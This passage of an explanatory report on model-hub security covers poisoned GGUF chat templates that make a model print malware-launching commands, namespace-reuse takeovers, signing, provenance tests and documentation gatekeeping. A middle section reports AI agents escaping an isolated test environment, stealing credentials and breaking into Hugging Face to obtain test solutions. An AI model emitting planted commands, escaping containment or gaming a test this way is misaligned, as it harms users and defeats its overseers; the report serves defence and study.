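Mir2k replaced both templates on November 26, and Faisal reports that it replaced them again about nine hours later. The new templates instructed the model to begin every reply with a line of commands. If a user pasted that line into a Windows command window, it would extract and start the hidden program. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

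A check made only at upload would have found nothing wrong with Mir2k's templates. Hugging Face scans again after every change, so it had another chance to detect a problem on November 26, but antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files.

File size may be part of the reason these uploads got past the hub. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) cites Hugging Face documentation that limits virus scans to files under 2 GB. One of Mir2k's models had nine billion weights, which would fit in 2 GB only if each were stored in less than two bits. Four or more bits is usual, so the file was almost certainly too big to scan. The timdedid models had only 1.7 billion weights and may have been small enough, but their malicious part was a few lines of text, which neither an antivirus program nor a pickle scanner is designed to assess.

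Hidden programs like Mir2k's should be easy to stop. A GGUF file's header gives the position of every block of weights, so a hub could reject any file that continues well past the last block, without identifying the extra data. Malicious templates are harder to stop because somebody has to decide what the text means. A hub could compare each new template with the previous version and with the original developer's, but uploaders also edit templates for harmless reasons.

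Users can protect themselves from later changes by requesting a specific commit. A user who had requested Mir2k's first version would have kept the clean template, but the file would still have had the Windows program at its end. KIberblick points out that a matching hash proves a file hasn't changed but doesn't prove it is harmless.

### What the scan could not detect

Düzgün scanned 3,273,389 public repositories and read 572,184 chat templates without running them. This is probably the broadest published search for poisoned templates, but it covers only what was public on one day. It would have missed an account that changed its template on November 27, and it would have missed Mir2k's templates if it had taken place two days earlier.

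Düzgün's published tool, gguf-radar, looks for hostile templates and hidden data. It isn't designed to analyse Python code of the kind Pluto found, and it can't detect a backdoor trained into the weights. EvilModel, a 2021 study Düzgün mentions, stored malware in the least significant digits of the weights. gguf-radar can rebuild a suspect file without its hidden data, but it doesn't change the weights, so malware stored there would remain.

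A careful attacker could also write a template that looks ordinary. The five templates Düzgün found contained instructions for the model to produce a command or for an agent to fetch a script, which are unusual enough to search for. A template with instructions to recommend a certain company, or to get certain facts wrong, would contain no command or web address. Düzgün's count of five therefore covers only fairly blatant attacks of one type that were online on November 26, and the number of malicious models on the hub could be much higher.

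### Why downloads are not victims

The title of Düzgün's post says the models reached more than 2,400 "victims", but Düzgün explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One user may download a model several times, and automated systems may download it every time they start.

Mir2k's two models account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, and anyone who fetched them before November 26 got a template without the trigger. Loading the later versions did no harm unless the victim was using Windows and ran the command that the model printed. The timdedid models, which account for the other 482 downloads, needed an agent that could run commands. Nobody has published a count of infected computers.

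The total had risen to 2,807 by November 28, according to Faisal, and some of the 379 extra downloads may have come from people investigating the report. Attackers can also inflate the figures. In May 2026 HiddenLayer found a counterfeit of an OpenAI model among the hub's top trending repositories, with over 200,000 downloads. PCrisk's *Hugging Face Pushed Infostealer Via Fake OpenAI Repository* reports that the researchers believed much of the count was probably faked to push the repository up the trending list.

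Harm is easier to measure in Pluto's case because the attacker was making money. Antipov reports that the main cryptocurrency wallet had received about $5,000. The researchers also saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator noticed. The $5,000 is a small return on 28,412 downloads, which suggests that few of them led to lasting infections, although the wallet wouldn't show computers that the attacker broke into but didn't use for mining.

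More than 2,428 people could have been affected, although Düzgün and Faisal both treat that figure as an upper limit. A company that downloads a model once and puts it in an internal registry can expose all its developers, and the figure leaves out downloads from other hubs.

### Who finds malicious models

Outsiders found the malicious models in all four cases, as they did in March and May. JFrog is only partly an outsider, since Hugging Face uses its scanner, but its researchers found a model that carried no warning on the hub. Pluto's researchers started from backups an attacker had forgotten, and JFrog's identified the attacker from secrets the attacker had leaked. A scanner that checks one file at a time isn't designed to detect clues like these.

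These cases can't show how much Hugging Face catches by itself, because security firms publish what they find, while files that the hub deletes soon after upload usually aren't written about. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes at least one other malicious model that the hub's scanners had noticed, in a repository that ran commands and collected information from the user's computer. Hugging Face had flagged it as unsafe, but it was still publicly available when Ali reported it in May. Leaving flagged files up is defensible when so many flags are false alarms, as long as someone then checks them.

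Hugging Face usually acts within about a day after someone reports a model. Confirmed cases are very rare for a hub of this size. Düzgün's five models are about one repository in 650,000. Adding Pluto's 31 repositories and all 13 from JFrog's case brings the total to 49, or roughly one in 67,000. These figures cover only discovered attacks, but they suggest that an ordinary user who picks a well-known publisher's model is unlikely to encounter an attack.

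### Copies that survive removal

Copies of a model can remain available after a hub removes its repository. When Pluto published its findings, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy under another account was still available on the same hub. After Hugging Face disabled timdedid's three models, a copy remained on Ollama, which has its own library of downloadable models. KIberblick found it there on November 29 with 173 downloads. Blocking or disabling a model also doesn't delete the files people have already downloaded.

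KIberblick identified the Ollama copy without downloading it. Ollama publishes a hash for each model file, and the copy's hash matched the one in Düzgün's report. Ollama or any other hub could have run the same comparison. If hubs shared the hashes of files they had removed for malware, each could find identical copies with almost no effort. An attacker could defeat the match by changing a single byte, but the copy on Ollama was still online, unchanged, two days after Düzgün published the hash.

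## Can anyone prove who published a model and what it was built from?

A hash can show whether a model file has changed since its release. A digital signature can link the file to a publisher, if the user knows whose signature to expect. Establishing what a model was built from is much harder. A hub usually has only the uploader's statement, though researchers can now often tell from the weights whether two models are related.

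### Hashes and pinned versions

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 scheme. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to make a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash. A user who knows the right hash can therefore download the file from an untrusted server and confirm that every byte is correct.

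The user still has to get the right hash from somewhere. If the only copy is on the page that offers the file, an attacker who can replace the file can replace the hash as well.

Requesting a model by its commit hash is called pinning. Without pinning, the usual loading command finds the repository by name and fetches whatever it contains that day.

### Abandoned account names

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how an attacker could take over a model's name without breaking into anything. A model's full name on Hugging Face combines an account name and a model name, as in the paper's fictional example DentalAI/toothfAIry. When an organization deleted its account, anyone could register the account name and upload a different model under the old full name. Programs that requested the model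 by name would then fetch the new one.

After a deletion, users get an error until somebody claims the name. A takeover is harder to notice if the organization first transferred its models to another account, for example after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new owner, so users may never notice the change. If an attacker then registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops working and users receive the attacker's model without interruption.

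Google's Vertex AI let customers deploy models directly from Hugging Face, and put a green check mark beside those that Google had verified it could deploy. Some of the marked models came from accounts that no longer existed. The researchers Saraf and Balassiano registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model that would give them remote control, and deployed it through Vertex AI, which gave them access to the container running the model. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them initial access to the customer's cloud environment.

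They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim, some in example notebooks and default settings. Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, offered several vulnerable models too. A user of one of these catalogues could have received a hostile model from Hugging Face without visiting the hub.

Google's check mark meant only that a model would run, and the replacement model ran. After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose accounts had disappeared, and it now blocks their deployment. If the scan looks only for missing accounts, an attacker who registers a missing account's name between scans could escape it. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed.

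Pinning would have stopped these attacks, because the attacker's repository would not contain the requested commit and the download would fail. Hugging Face could also prevent them by permanently retiring the names of deleted accounts.

### Checking a signed model

A pinned hash identifies a set of files but doesn't show who made them. A digital signature can show this, using a pair of linked keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. Signing software combines the private key with a hash of the files to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed those files and that they haven't changed since.

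The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing tool lists the hash of every file in the model and signs the list. The list covers the configuration and tokenizer as well as the weights, so verification would also fail if someone edited the chat template after signing.

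A publisher can sign a model with its own keys or company certificates. It can also use Sigstore, an open-source signing system that removes the need to guard a private key for years. The signer logs in through an identity provider, such as a company's login service, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate. Sigstore also records the signing in a public log, which the publisher can check for signatures that someone else has made in its name.

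IBM signs some of its Granite models with Sigstore. IBM's *Signature verification* describes how to check one:

1. Download the complete repository, including the large weight files, and don't add, remove or edit anything.
2. Install the free model-signing tool.
3. Run its verification command with the signature file, the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com and the address of IBM's login service.

The tool recomputes the hash of every file, compares the results with the signed list, and checks that the signature belongs to the identity the user entered. The user has to supply that identity because anyone can make a valid signature. Someone who uploads a fake Granite model can sign it as themselves, and the check fails only because the user entered IBM's identity. If the user had copied the expected identity from the fake's model card, the check would succeed. Publishers therefore need to announce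 their signing identities somewhere an impostor can't edit, such as the company's website.

### Who signs models

Signing is still so uncommon that users can infer little from a missing signature. IBM calls its own signing experimental and warns that later changes may break it. Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, the largest hub will belong to a company that already signs the models in its own catalogue. A guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, still lists further standardization among its future directions.

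OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Kaggle prototype that signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's identity on the hub. Access controls determine who may sign for an organization, and the hub displays the result. This is much easier for uploaders, but the signature proves only that someone with access to the account uploaded the files, and that could be someone who had stolen the account.

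Hugging Face lets users sign commits, the recorded changes to a repository, with an older tool called GPG. Its *Signing commits with GPG* warns that Git, the system that records commits, controls who may upload but doesn't authenticate the author's name, so anyone could submit a change to their own repository under Elon Musk's name. To earn a "Verified" badge, a user adds a public key to their account and signs the commit with the matching private key. The hub labels a commit "Unverified" if it can't verify the signature, and doesn't label unsigned commits.

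The badge ties a commit to a Hugging Face account, not to a company, and an attacker with full control of the account could presumably add a new key and get the badge. Publishers can also include an OMS signature in a repository as an ordinary file, but users have to verify it themselves, and few will do so if most models are unsigned.

### What a signature does not show

A signature can't show that the publisher signed the model it meant to release. Google (2025) says that signing during training and checking at every later step lets users trust a model, assuming the training infrastructure is "trustworthy and not compromised". If an intruder changes the weights before the developer signs them, the signature makes the altered model look official. Signing as soon as training ends leaves less time for tampering, but it can't detect changes made during training.

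A valid signature also doesn't make a file safe to load or prove that the model was built from the base model it names. Whoever uploaded the hidden Windows malware that Düzgün found, for example, could have signed every version.

A signature also doesn't carry over to a converted model. Quantizing a model changes its bytes, so the developer's signature no longer matches. Someone who downloads a GGUF conversion of a signed model needs a signature from whoever converted it, and a reason to trust that person. This gap is serious because people who run models on ordinary computers mostly use such conversions.

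### The OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face had to work out whether an intruder had changed any of the models it stores. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure through the software that processes datasets. The intruder had taken credentials and reached several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents they were.

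OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that the agents were its own. According to its technical report, they were taking an internal cybersecurity test and escaped the environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might have material that would help them solve the tasks. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from about 17,600 recorded actions. Its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), also describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test solutions.

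OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers, obtained administrator-level access to one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They also found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. With one of these credentials, an attacker could upload a new version of a model under its real publisher's name. The page would show the correct account name, so users would be protected only if they had pinned an earlier version or noticed that the new one lacked a signature.

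Neither company found that the agents had altered a stored model. Hugging Face first reported that it had no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or the demonstration apps it hosts, and that it had verified its own published software as clean. The later timeline stated more firmly that the agents had accessed the contents of only five customer datasets, which seemed to be connected to the test, and that no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected.

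OpenAI's report describes agents creating repositories and using public datasets to pass along stolen data, but it doesn't describe them changing anyone's model. The closest they came was modifying one of Hugging Face's private source-code repositories and proposing to merge the change, but the proposal was closed without being merged or released.

The models were very probably untouched, especially since the agents were looking for test answers. Both companies brought in outside security specialists, but the public still has to rely largely on the companies' reading of their logs. A developer that had kept hashes of its original files could check its models without trusting Hugging Face, and users could do the same for signed models. If a model was unsigned and its uploader kept no records, users would have to trust Hugging Face.

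### How a hub records a base model

On Hugging Face, uploaders can name the base model in the metadata at the top of the model card, and the hub uses those entries to draw a family tree of models.

Uploaders have reasons to falsify the entries. A company might present a modified model as its own work to avoid the original licence or to impress investors. Another uploader might claim that a model was built from a famous one to attract downloads. False entries also prevent developers who find a fault in a base model from warning the users of descendants they don't know about. Statistical comparisons of the models can reveal some false entries.

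### Testing descent from the weights

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked whether two models started from separate sets of random weights. A model's weights are set at random before training begins. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, small calculating elements with their own weights. Their order is arbitrary, so shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers.

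Two models trained separately therefore have no reason to put similar units in the same positions. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, changes the units' weights but normally leaves each unit in its place. The researchers' test matches every unit in one model with its most similar partner in the other, using each partner once. It then measures how closely the partners' positions agree, using the Spearman rank correlation:

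r = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units, and d is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's. In a layer with four units, if units 1, 2, 3 and 4 match partners 1, 2, 3 and 4, every d is zero and r is 1. If they match partners 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 10, so r = 1 − 60/60 = 0.

With thousands of units, even a fairly weak correlation is very unlikely to arise by chance. The test converts each layer's result into a p-value, the probability of a match at least that strong if the models were independent, and then combines the p-values. The table shows some results for the seven-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2. It also shows how much the models' predictions differed from Llama 2's, where a number closer to zero means a bigger difference.

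| Model compared with Llama 2 | Derived from Llama 2? | Difference in predictions (log scale) | p-value from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | No | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | −8.38 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | About 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Code Llama | Yes | −10.62 | About 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Llemma | Yes | −10.24 | About 10⁻³⁰⁸ |

The p-values separate the two groups completely, and 10⁻³⁰⁸ is the smallest number the software could report. Llemma's developers had trained it on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as Meta used for Llama 2, but its relationship to Llama 2 was still obvious. The models' predictions were a poor guide to ancestry, because those of the original Llama, which Meta trained separately, were closer to Llama 2's than those of any of the three descendants.

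The researchers compared all 210 pairs of 21 models and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. They also trained two nearly identical models on the same data from different random starting points, and compared them at four stages of training with four versions of the test. One of the 16 resulting p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce, and none was close to those of the related models. A larger comparison confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2.

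Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the basic test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which doesn't change the model's answers. The researchers designed a second test to handle shuffling. In the models they studied, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and a shuffle has to move both together or the answers change. The test matches the units once using each set and checks whether the two matchings agree.

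This version also identified all 69 related pairs. It still worked after the researchers retrained any one of Vicuna's 32 layers from scratch. They could also trace layers of a small Llama 3.2 model to the larger Llama 3.1 model from which Meta had cut it down. The second test's p-values have no mathematical guarantee, though they behaved as expected on the 141 unrelated pairs. An attacker might still evade the test with a transformation that the researchers didn't try.

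Even a perfect result would show only that two models share an origin, not whether one was built from the other or both were built from a third. The test also counts a model as independent if its developer trained it on another model's answers, a method called distillation. A company could copy much of a rival's model this way and pass.

A hub is well placed to run such a test because it has the weights. It could compare each upload with the base model its uploader named, and perhaps with a few dozen popular ones, rather than comparing all 3 million models on Hugging Face with each other, which would take about 4.5 trillion comparisons. This would catch many false claims about which model an upload was built from, and a person would only have to review the uploads that failed.

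### Testing descent from the answers

If the suspected parent or the child is available only through an API, the tester can't compare weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compared replies instead. They gave both models the same random prompts and counted how often the replies began with the same token. They chose prompts without an obvious continuation, since almost any model will complete "To be or not to" with "be".

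The share of matching tokens means little alone, because unrelated models often agree. The researchers therefore measured how often the suspected child also agreed with several control models known to be unrelated to it. For example, if it agrees with the suspected parent on 45% of prompts and with the controls on 20% to 30%, the tester checks whether the gap between the parent and every control is too large to be chance. If so, the tester classifies the child as derived from the parent.

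On two collections with more than 600 models in total, the test had a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90%, so 5% to 10% of the relationships it reported were wrong and it missed 10% to 20% of the real ones. These are good results for a method that needs no access to the weights, but a hub shouldn't remove a model on this evidence alone. The share of false reports would rise if a hub tested uploads against many unlikely parents, because a smaller share of the pairs would be related.

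The result depends heavily on the choice of controls. If the suspected parent and child were trained on similar data and the controls were not, the pair may agree more often for that reason alone. Zhu and colleagues' results for the original Llama show how large that effect can be. Heavy fine-tuning can also hide a real relationship. The models in the study had at most 4 billion weights, and the researchers assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test.

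*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) starts with a list of possible ancestors and repeatedly selects those that are unusually similar to the model, until none stands out. The selected set is meant to include all the true relatives with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This method suits models made by merging several others.

*Stemma* (2026) needs only ordinary text from the suspected child model, but the tester must have the parent model's full next-token scores. The method accounts for a provider who knows how it generally works, but not for one who detects the test questions or alters its answers to them. A company hiding a licence violation would have good reason to do so, which makes passing any of these answer-based tests weak evidence of innocence.

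### Bills of materials and training data

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An AI version can list a model's base model, datasets, software libraries, licences and file hashes. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. If developers filled in these lists honestly, a company that learned of a poisoned dataset could search its records for every affected model within minutes.

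Both formats record a model's lineage as metadata but don't verify it cryptographically, according to a draft Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add training data sources and hardware to the OMS signature format. This would show who made a claim about the data and prevent anyone from later changing it without being detected, which would be useful if the claim ended up in court. But the claim could still have been false when the developer signed it.

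Sharif's draft proposes a chain of signed statements in which each stage, from training data to final answer, refers to the one before. But a developer can hash one dataset and train on another. Ruling that out would require trustworthy evidence from the training run itself, which a hub doesn't see. Repeating the run would cost about as much as the original and might not reproduce the same weights.

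Tests of descent don't show what data a model was trained on. Zhu and colleagues designed theirs to work regardless of either model's training data, and the two models they trained on identical data looked unrelated when tested. A hub could use such a test to confirm that a medical chatbot descends from Llama 2, but it would still have to take the uploader's word for whose medical records were used to train it.

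## How much assurance does gatekeeping on documentation give?

A hub can see a model's files but not its training, so it has to ask the uploader how the model was trained. It can require answers before listing the model, and a program can easily reject an empty form. But the hub often can't tell whether an answer is true.

### What a hub can ask for

The main document is the model card. On Hugging Face, it has a machine-readable header, which lists details such as the licence, the base model and the names of the training datasets, followed by free text, for which Hugging Face offers a template. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the template with 39 entries, from training data to a contact address. Uploaders can ignore all of it, and more than 60% of the models on the hub had no card, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*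 (2025).

A hub can also require a licence, which sets the legal terms on which other people may use the model. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use, if anyone who passes the work on keeps the licence text and copyright notice. The OpenRAIL licences, which Hugging Face has promoted, forbid particular uses, such as trying to predict who will commit crimes. Some developers put their prohibitions in a separate acceptable use policy.

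Hubs also rely partly on the uploader's description of a model's purpose to enforce their rules. The code-hosting site GitHub bans projects "designed for" making sexual images of people without their consent, and considers how a project is marketed. Hugging Face's content policy uses similar language. ConductAtlas, which tracks company policies, reports that uploaders must now also take steps to reduce the risk of misuse before uploading.

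Downloaders can face conditions as well. On Hugging Face, an uploader can "gate" a model, requiring users to accept its terms and share their contact details before downloading the files. Meta was stricter with Llama 2 in 2023. It gave Hugging Face a list of approved email addresses, and only people with those addresses could download the model from Meta's repository.

### Which answers a hub can check

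The entries on a typical card differ in what a hub would need in order to check them.

| What the hub needs | Typical entries | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The files | Architecture, number of weights, vocabulary size, file format | Whether the card matches the files |
| The running model and the test data | Benchmark scores, languages, some limitations | Whether it gets the same results |
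| The developer's records | Training data, filtering, energy use, intended purpose | Who made the statement, and when |

A hub can verify only a handful of the template's 39 entries from the files, mainly those on model type and architecture. Tests on the weights can also expose many false claims about the base model. For most of the other entries, the hub has to rely on what the uploader says.

A hub can only partly check some entries. It can see whether a repository contains the text of its licence, but whether the uploader has the right to offer the model on those terms depends on where everything in it came from. Consent raises the same difficulty. Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without the consent of the people it shows, and the company's *Announcing our new Community Policy* emphasizes the "intrinsic value" of consent. But a hub can't tell from the weights of a model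 that imitates a woman's face whether she agreed to it.

Kadasi and colleagues tried to check the benchmark scores on the model cards of the 500 most downloaded models for sentiment analysis, the task of classifying text as positive, negative or neutral. About 60% of the cards gave no score. Of the models with a usable score, about 88% did worse in the researchers' tests than on their cards, and the researchers concluded that most of the uploaders had overstated performance.

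That conclusion is too strong, because almost none of the cards gave details of the test data and the researchers had to substitute datasets from similar fields. Models usually do worse on unfamiliar data, so an uploader who reported an honest score could easily have ended up among the 88%. The study does show that outsiders couldn't reproduce the published scores. A hub that wanted checkable scores would have to require the exact test set, metric and settings, and then pay to run the test.

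### How much the cards contain

Estimates of completeness vary enormously depending on which models are studied and what counts as an answer. Chae, Kim and colleagues searched the cards of Hugging Face's 500 most downloaded models for safety-related words (*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026). Erfan, Ryan and Rahman used an automatic tool to extract information about every model with more than 100 downloads (*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, 2026). Kadasi and colleagues had four people read each card.

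| Study | Models | Licence given | Training data given | Risks or limitations given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded | 85% | Not reported | 75% (safety terms) |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with over 100 downloads | 73% | 39% | 17% (limitations), 10% (safety risks) |
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 for sentiment analysis | Not reported | 32% | 4% |

The last column ranges from 4% to 75% partly because a keyword search can count a vague warning. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often consist of disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", with no tests or descriptions of observed failures.

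Erfan and colleagues' tool probably missed a lot. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which can't be right. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. The tool found a description for nearly every model, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than a placeholder. The tool itself may have supplied some of the placeholders. A hub that checked only whether the description field was filled in would still have accepted all the placeholders.

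*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier audit in which only about 35% of all models on the hub had a recognizable licence tag. The share rises to 73% among models with more than 100 downloads and 85% among the top 500. Documentation of training data also rises, from 7% of all models to 39% of those with more than 100 downloads. People who use only well-known models therefore get better documentation than the hub-wide averages suggest.

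Within the top 500, however, Chae and colleagues found no relationship between a model's downloads and the amount of safety language on its card. The developer mattered more, with cards from Meta and Google containing more safety terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. Kadasi and colleagues found that more popular models had fuller cards, with a correlation of about 0.6. But their sample ranged from a few heavily used models to hundreds that hardly anyone downloads, which may explain the difference.

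A hub could quickly raise all these percentages by refusing incomplete cards, and uploaders could have language models write the complete ones. *MetaGAI* (2026) offers a benchmark for machine-written cards, and *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) presents a way to produce them. Such tools help developers who have the facts but don't want to fill in forms. They can't recover facts that nobody recorded, as *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* points out about automatic summaries.

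Strictly requiring complete documentation could backfire. Someone who fine-tuned another developer's model may not know what data the original was trained on, and if they honestly left that entry blank, the hub would turn them away. A less scrupulous uploader could have a language model invent a plausible answer and get listed.

Chae and colleagues propose a longer template, with entries for a model's ancestors, any other models that shaped its training, and the results of safety tests. A hub could repeat the safety tests, but it would have to take most of the other new entries on trust, as it does with the old ones.

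### What a licence label is worth

Licences should be easy to document in a model card, since the standard ones are short public documents. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 4,077 Hugging Face models with permissive labels. Only 4.2% included the licence text, and 3.2% included both the text and a copyright notice. Among GitHub applications that used such models, 74.2% included both. A hub could detect missing licence text automatically and ask for it during upload, so this gap mostly reflects what hubs have chosen to require.

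It is harder to check whether the label is true. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains, each linking a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. One popular model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is labelled Apache 2.0 and is used by 1,656 GitHub applications. Its card lists 21 training datasets, of which nine have no declared licence and three have licences that require derived works to keep the same terms.

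The 62.3% are not proven violations, because courts haven't settled when a dataset's terms bind a model trained on it. The researchers also could study only models whose uploaders had declared their data. But a developer can't find out about the nine unlicensed datasets by reading "Apache 2.0" on the model page.

Restrictions on use also tend to disappear when models are built into applications. Where every licence in a chain was known, AI-specific licences, such as OpenRAIL and Meta's Llama licence, carried over from model to application in only 4.2% of cases. For the code-writing model StarCoder, 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence had dropped its terms. An earlier audit by the same group, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), found that 35.5% of the steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. The two percentages measure different things,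 but both suggest that if a hub required a licence banning surveillance, the ban would often reach nobody beyond the first downloader.

### Enforcing rules by description

Hugging Face's chief executive first suggested adding disclaimers to GPT-4chan, which would not have changed the model itself. When a student entered ordinary tweets into its online demonstration, the model produced a racial slur on the first attempt and, on the third, turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Gorwa and Veale report that the staff also looked for a licence or access rule that would limit the model to research, couldn't find one that would work, and blocked the model.

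Hugging Face has also used licence terms to justify removals. In 2023 it took down a model that apparently imitated the singing voice of Xi Jinping, China's leader. Staff cited the licence of the underlying voice software, which prohibited political activities. Hugging Face later said the rights holder had requested the removal. Gorwa and Veale warn that a hub that enforces every custom licence has to interpret any odd condition a developer includes. In this case, the ban on political activities could have covered ordinary political satire.

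Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, relied on its uploaders more directly. It promised in its 2023 rules that a human moderator would review new images from any model marked as representing a real person or a minor. But Gorwa and Veale found that the review seemed to happen only if the uploader had applied the mark. Anyone making abusive material had a reason to leave the mark off, and journalists at 404 Media found that some users hid a model's subject behind coded terms.

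Gated downloads are similarly weak because hubs don't verify the contact details that users enter. Gorwa and Veale suggest that the sign-up wall may be "friction theatre", a psychological hurdle more than a real barrier. Someone can get through it with a false name and a new email address. Meta's list for Llama 2 was a more serious check because Meta decided who was on it, but most small developers lack the staff and motivation to vet strangers. An approved user can also pass the files on.

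### Abliterated models

Whether a hub removes a model may depend on a few words in its name. In October 2026, Hugging Face took down an abliterated version of the open-weight language model GLM-5.3 whose name ended in "abliterated-for-offensive-cyber". Stokel-Walker reported in November that the same uploader, Audnai, still offered another GLM-5.3 model on the hub. Its name was identical except that it stopped after "abliterated", and users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Stokel-Walker doesn't report whether the two models had the same weights, which Hugging Face could have checked in seconds by comparing their hashes.

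Careful wording doesn't explain every model that stayed up, though. Another uploader described a GLM-5.3 derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware, and that model was still available too. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. Perhaps somebody had complained only about the removed model.

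The company would have trouble writing a simple rule even if it wanted one. Its policy bans models designed to break into systems, but not the thousands that simply no longer refuse requests. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process only "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, was more worried. He acknowledged that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but said a public hub makes the stripped model available to everyone.

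Hugging Face has long preferred to judge difficult models individually. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes analysing "the tensions in play for each context". That is reasonable for a few models, but a moderator who has thousands to review and doesn't run them has little to go on except their names, tags and descriptions.

### Nudification tools

The argument for case-by-case judgement is much weaker for tools that make fake nude pictures of real people. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, published in June 2026, found more than a dozen from a single user. They were LoRAs, small add-on files that adjust an image model, in this case to imitate particular politicians, officials and commentators. Their filenames showed that they were meant for a model known mainly for pornography. The hub's policy plainly forbids such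 tools, and a reviewer could tell that these broke it without running them.

Hugging Face had been warned a year earlier, when Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described similar tools aimed at celebrities. The company removed some, but not all, of those tools after Transformer sent it the addresses. In June 2026 most of the uploaders from that investigation still seemed to have accounts, though some or all of their files were gone.

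Models removed from one hub can also reappear on another. In 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models that imitated real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

### Do such rules select for careful wording?

A listing requirement separates good uploaders from bad ones only if the bad ones find it harder to meet. Writing a harmless-sounding description takes everyone about the same effort. It may even take an honest developer more, since they have to dig out old records and a liar doesn't. On this argument, a ban on models with a stated harmful purpose mostly removes uploaders who are open about that purpose, while the rest learn to write "unrestricted" instead of "for offensive cyber".

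The two Audnai models and Civitai's optional tags fit this prediction. The nudification tools so far don't, because their uploaders were still putting the purpose in the filename after a year of bad publicity. They probably did so partly because enforcement is weak, and partly because hiding a tool's purpose from moderators also hides it from the people who want it. Coded terms avoid this problem only when the audience knows the code. A hub that searched filenames seriously would therefore at least push uploaders towards wording that makes their tools harder to find.

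Even an accurate description may not reveal how people will use a model. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, tested this for the research group AI Forensics by setting up their own image-editing tools as Hugging Face Spaces, which are small applications that visitors can use in a browser. They didn't market the tools as sexual. Visitors who submitted a request got an error message instead of a picture.

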